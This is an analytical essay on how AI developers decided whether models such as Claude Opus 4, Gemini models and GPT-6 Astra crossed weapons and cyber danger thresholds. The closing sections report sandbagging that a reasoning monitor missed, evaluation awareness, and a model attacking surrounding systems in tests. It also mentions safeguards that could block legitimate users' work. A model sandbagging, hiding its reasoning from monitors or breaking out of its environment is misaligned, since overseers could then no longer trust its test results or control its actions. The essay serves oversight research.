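Google released the Gemini 4 models more cautiously. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google gave Argon first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders and credited the model with finding a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Four weeks later Google announced Carbon, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Defenders again got access first, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026).

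Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Argon against the cyber CCL and separately evaluates how well its safeguards cover cyber misuse. Google also protects models that have only reached the alert threshold, so a restricted release does not by itself mean that a model has reached the CCL. But giving defenders a head start makes most sense if Google thinks attackers would gain a lot from the same model.

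### Anthropic's verdicts on weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold, for known weapons, concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's suite included question sets, long written virology tasks and probing by experts. It also included a trial in which people spent up to two days planning, on paper only, how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards.

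According to Anthropic's system card for the model, these plans scored an average of 25% with the internet alone, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The uplift was therefore about 1.7-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.5-fold for Opus 4. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold uplift would add significant risk and that the risk would remain acceptable at 2.8-fold or less.

Opus 4's uplift was below the lower mark, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This was sensible because the scores for Opus 4 and the internet group each had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. The true scores could have been anywhere from 50% and 38%, a 1.3-fold uplift, to 76% and 12%, a more than sixfold uplift.

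The upper mark, a fivefold uplift, was also flawed because no model could have reached it in this trial. People with only the internet scored 25%, so even perfect plans from people using a model would have been only a fourfold improvement. The trial could help to show that a model was safe or leave the question open, but it could not have shown that a model was dangerous by Anthropic's standard.

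Anthropic released Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included stronger defences against theft of the weights and classifiers that block help with such weapons. The company said it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. Sonnet 4 kept the existing, lighter protections.

Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 had reached its higher threshold, but found that judgement harder to make with each new model. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, it considered the case less clear than it would have liked. In April 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, citing weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and in choosing which ideas to pursue.

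This argument fits the threshold well, since a world-leading specialist's value lies largely in that kind of judgement. METR's later observation that Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task also supports the argument, although it comes from a single task. But experts have to decide how weak the model's judgement must be to fall below the threshold, without a score that critics could dispute.

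OpenAI uses scored tests for a similar threshold, called Critical in biology, which covers helping experts develop a new threat. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests in which a model predicts the results of biological experiments, most of them unpublished. All four measure the ability to do dangerous design work only indirectly.

| What the model predicts | Pass mark | Astra's best score | GPT-5.6 Sol |
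|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered viral shells package | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How bacterial viruses and their hosts evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | No result given |

Astra clearly improved on only one of the tests for which the system card gives both models' scores, so OpenAI can cite the trend as well as the gap between Astra's scores and the pass marks. The pass marks are tentative. OpenAI said they were difficult to set, and for three of the tests it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. An outsider can confirm that a score of 0.45 is below a pass mark of 0.75, but can't check whether a model becomes dangerous at 0.75 or at 0.5.

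### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's verdict on Astra's cyber abilities changed in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September it said that Astra did meet the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

The Critical level covers attacks that a model carries out on well-defended systems with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had already retired the tests it used for the High level, including its capture-the-flag exercises, because models had saturated them. To test Astra, it combined harder automated tests with attacks on real software, which its own experts supervised. Irregular tested the model separately.

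| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of private programs, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software similar to OpenAI's own barriers | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Irregular's seven hardest challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

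ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort. This was the most striking score but also the least reliable, because OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

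OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Finding them was much stronger evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised them.

The tests closest to the threshold used widely deployed products. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 assistant agents. Human experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then noticed that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system from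 an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were less decisive. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results may be compatible, since OpenAI and Irregular may have defined "hardened" differently. Irregular also tested without access to the public internet, and OpenAI may have allowed more time or more agents.

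The threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two in detail, so on a strict reading the published evidence doesn't prove that the threshold was met. The finding still seems right. A model that can break into a current browser and an operating system within two days, without advice, is unlikely to be limited to those two products. Waiting for more examples would have meant treating such a model as less dangerous in the meantime.

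### What OpenAI did before it was sure

OpenAI acted on the doubt in August, before reaching a verdict. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, encrypted saved versions of the model and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

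Some of the pauses had another cause. OpenAI says it halted certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back larger runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest paused run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra had reached Critical.

OpenAI restarted the run because it considered its new requirements sufficient. That is consistent with its framework, which requires a halt at the Critical level only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But the same company wrote the requirements, judged whether it had met them and stood to lose from any further delay.

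Before release, OpenAI also trained Astra to resist misuse. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore added classifiers outside the model, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts and monitoring that can stop a task. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

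OpenAI warned that these protections might slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Whether doubt counts as crossing

The three companies all strengthen protections when they cannot rule out a threshold, but they don't all record the model as having crossed it.

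| Model and danger | Initial verdict | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, weapons | Could not rule out the CCL | Not reached |
| Claude Opus 4, known weapons | Could not rule out the threshold | None at release |
| Astra, biology at High | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Open to revision after laboratory studies |
| Astra, cyber at Critical | Could not rule out the threshold | Reached |

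Google has a formal label for such cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and applies protections to any model that receives it. The decision includes a safety margin for the limits of Google's tests and threat models. Google can later remove the label, as it did for Deep Think after further analysis.

A precautionary verdict can last a long time, however. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because the model beat three of four pass marks on laboratory troubleshooting. Two of those three tests may be saturated, and OpenAI says that trials with people could still change the conclusion. Such trials take months, so the verdict may still stand when the company has a better model.

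How a company counts refusals can also decide the result. On one OpenAI test with 60 questions about hands-on biology, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the pass mark of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. Astra's score without refusals would probably fall somewhere between, because it would not have answered every refused question correctly. Counting refusals as correct is therefore cautious, since it is more likely to overstate a model's dangerous capabilities than to understate them.

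These rules could have led to different verdicts on the same model, so "not reached" doesn't mean the same thing in every company's report. If Anthropic had relied only on its central estimate of 2.5-fold uplift, it could have declared Opus 4 below the threshold. If Google had required proof that Gemini 3 Pro was far below the CCL, the model's success on 11 of 12 hard challenges would have made that difficult to show, and "cannot rule out" might have been the more natural verdict.

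Precaution is the better rule when the protections are not too burdensome and the harm is irreversible. It is harder to follow when doubt has serious consequences for the developer, as it did for OpenAI at the Critical level. A company that has to pause whenever it is unsure has a strong incentive to become sure, and it can usually choose which further tests to run. OpenAI reached the less convenient conclusion about Astra, but by then it also believed its safeguards were good enough to release the model.

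A company can also change what its verdicts mean by revising its framework. Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for weapons under an earlier version. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on a set of biology benchmarks, yet did not reach the alert threshold under version 3, which Google describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. Google had reasons for the change, since Gemini 3 Pro's answers about weapons were accurate but rarely new or detailed enough to act on, and outside testers found that it sometimes made less-trained people do worse. The revised threshold may well reflect the danger more accurately. But part of the difference between the two verdicts comes from the revision, and a reader who compares only the verdicts would miss this and conclude that Google's newer model was less worrying in this area.

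### Who decides and what outsiders can check

The developer makes the final decision in every case. At Google, cybersecurity experts review the scores and decide whether a model has reached the CCL. Anthropic's policy in 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra's safeguards, and the company's leadership decided that they were sufficient for a public launch.

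These people know far more about the models than anyone outside, but they work for companies that profit from releasing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* welcomed the Astra pause as a sign that the framework had some force. It also called the norm fragile, because there was no outside referee and Anthropic had withdrawn its own pledge to pause, and described commercial pressure as the real test.

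OpenAI replied partly by pointing to its record. In its August statement, it said it had written the framework well before models came close to these levels, and had followed the same approach in June 2025 as its models approached High in biology. Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), said its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because Anthropic models had also broken into outside systems during tests.

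Axios also observed that neither company was stopping development. Both were releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, and OpenAI was pausing some work. Critics who want them to stop will find this inadequate whatever the test results, but it is roughly what the companies committed to in their frameworks.

Outsiders need published evidence to dispute a verdict, and the amount published varies greatly. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics said broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The model was the first to reach Google's cyber alert threshold, and for a time the public could use it without knowing that it had.

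When Google did publish a model card, an AI governance expert called it meagre. According to Fortune, Google replied that it would release a fuller report once per model family. The expert worried that specialised versions, such as those trained for coding or cybersecurity, would then have no published results, even though extra training can greatly change a model's behaviour. The later Gemini 3 Pro report resolves much of the complaint about detail, but the worry about specialised versions is still reasonable.

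Other developers have disclosed less. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' disclosures, notes that Meta reported expert-designed tests for weapons risks but no quantitative results. Without such results, readers can't tell how close the model came to having a dangerous capability.

Even the detailed reports leave out evidence sceptics would want. Google has not described its 13 complete attacks in detail or named its outside testers. OpenAI has published only a summary of its internal report on safeguards, and has withheld the names of the products Astra broke into to protect people who still use vulnerable versions. Such secrecy is often justified, and the practical alternative to publication is to have independent reviewers see the private material, as Irregular and SecureBio did for parts of Astra's testing.

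Irregular's results are valuable mainly because they complicate OpenAI's verdict and OpenAI still published them. Readers learn more from such a disagreement than from an outside test that a company describes only as consistent with its own results. OpenAI also keeps a dated list of changes to the system card. Six days after release, it added that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable.

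Critics may also find it hard to say what a wrong decision would have been. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging, although every member company treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Without an agreed standard, outsiders can show that a company's evidence is weak, but they can rarely prove that its verdict is false.

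### Models that recognise tests

All of these verdicts depend on the assumption that a low score reflects low ability. But a model that recognises the test could also score low by deliberately holding back, which is called sandbagging.

Some models reason about the test while they take it. OpenAI checks Astra's written reasoning for "metagaming", where the model thinks about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and not only about the task. In the more serious cases, the model acts on these thoughts in a way that makes the result less meaningful. The check covers only what the model writes down, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

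The problem is most obvious for tests of behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of one set of runs, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of these results.

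Capability tests are partly protected against sandbagging because a model can't fake a skill it lacks. It may pass by cheating or from memory, but careful graders can look for both. When Astra broke into a current browser, it could not have been faking the skill. Sandbagging therefore threatens only verdicts that a model falls below a danger threshold, such as the finding that Astra had not reached Critical in biology.

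OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, without being detected. When testers told it to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. The same monitor flagged nearly all of the questions GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

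Testers had told the model to underperform, so this demonstrates an ability. When they merely mentioned that somebody was monitoring its reasoning, the monitor worked about as well as before. A fall of 16 percentage points would not hide the ability of a model far above a pass mark, but it could easily move a model from just above the mark to just below it.

AISI's own tests of Astra also give some cause for concern. The model followed instructions about what to include in its written reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from less than four. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it had no time to test whether the model could evade monitoring in longer tasks. Still, a model that can reason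 more without writing it down leaves less evidence of why it failed.

Google has tried to measure the underlying abilities directly. Gemini 3 Pro solved only three of 11 challenges on understanding its own situation and one of four on acting without raising suspicion. Google concluded that the model was too weak at both to cause severe harm through deception, although outside evaluators had seen it deceive strategically in limited circumstances. These scores also make it less likely that the model deliberately failed the 13 complete attacks.

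That inference could be wrong, because a model skilled enough to hide its abilities could also deliberately fail the tests of hiding. The risk of error was small for Gemini 3 Pro, whose weaknesses appeared consistently across many kinds of test, but it is larger for the models of late 2026. The weapons chapter of the Gemini 4 Argon report includes a separate assessment of evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could degrade as models improve.
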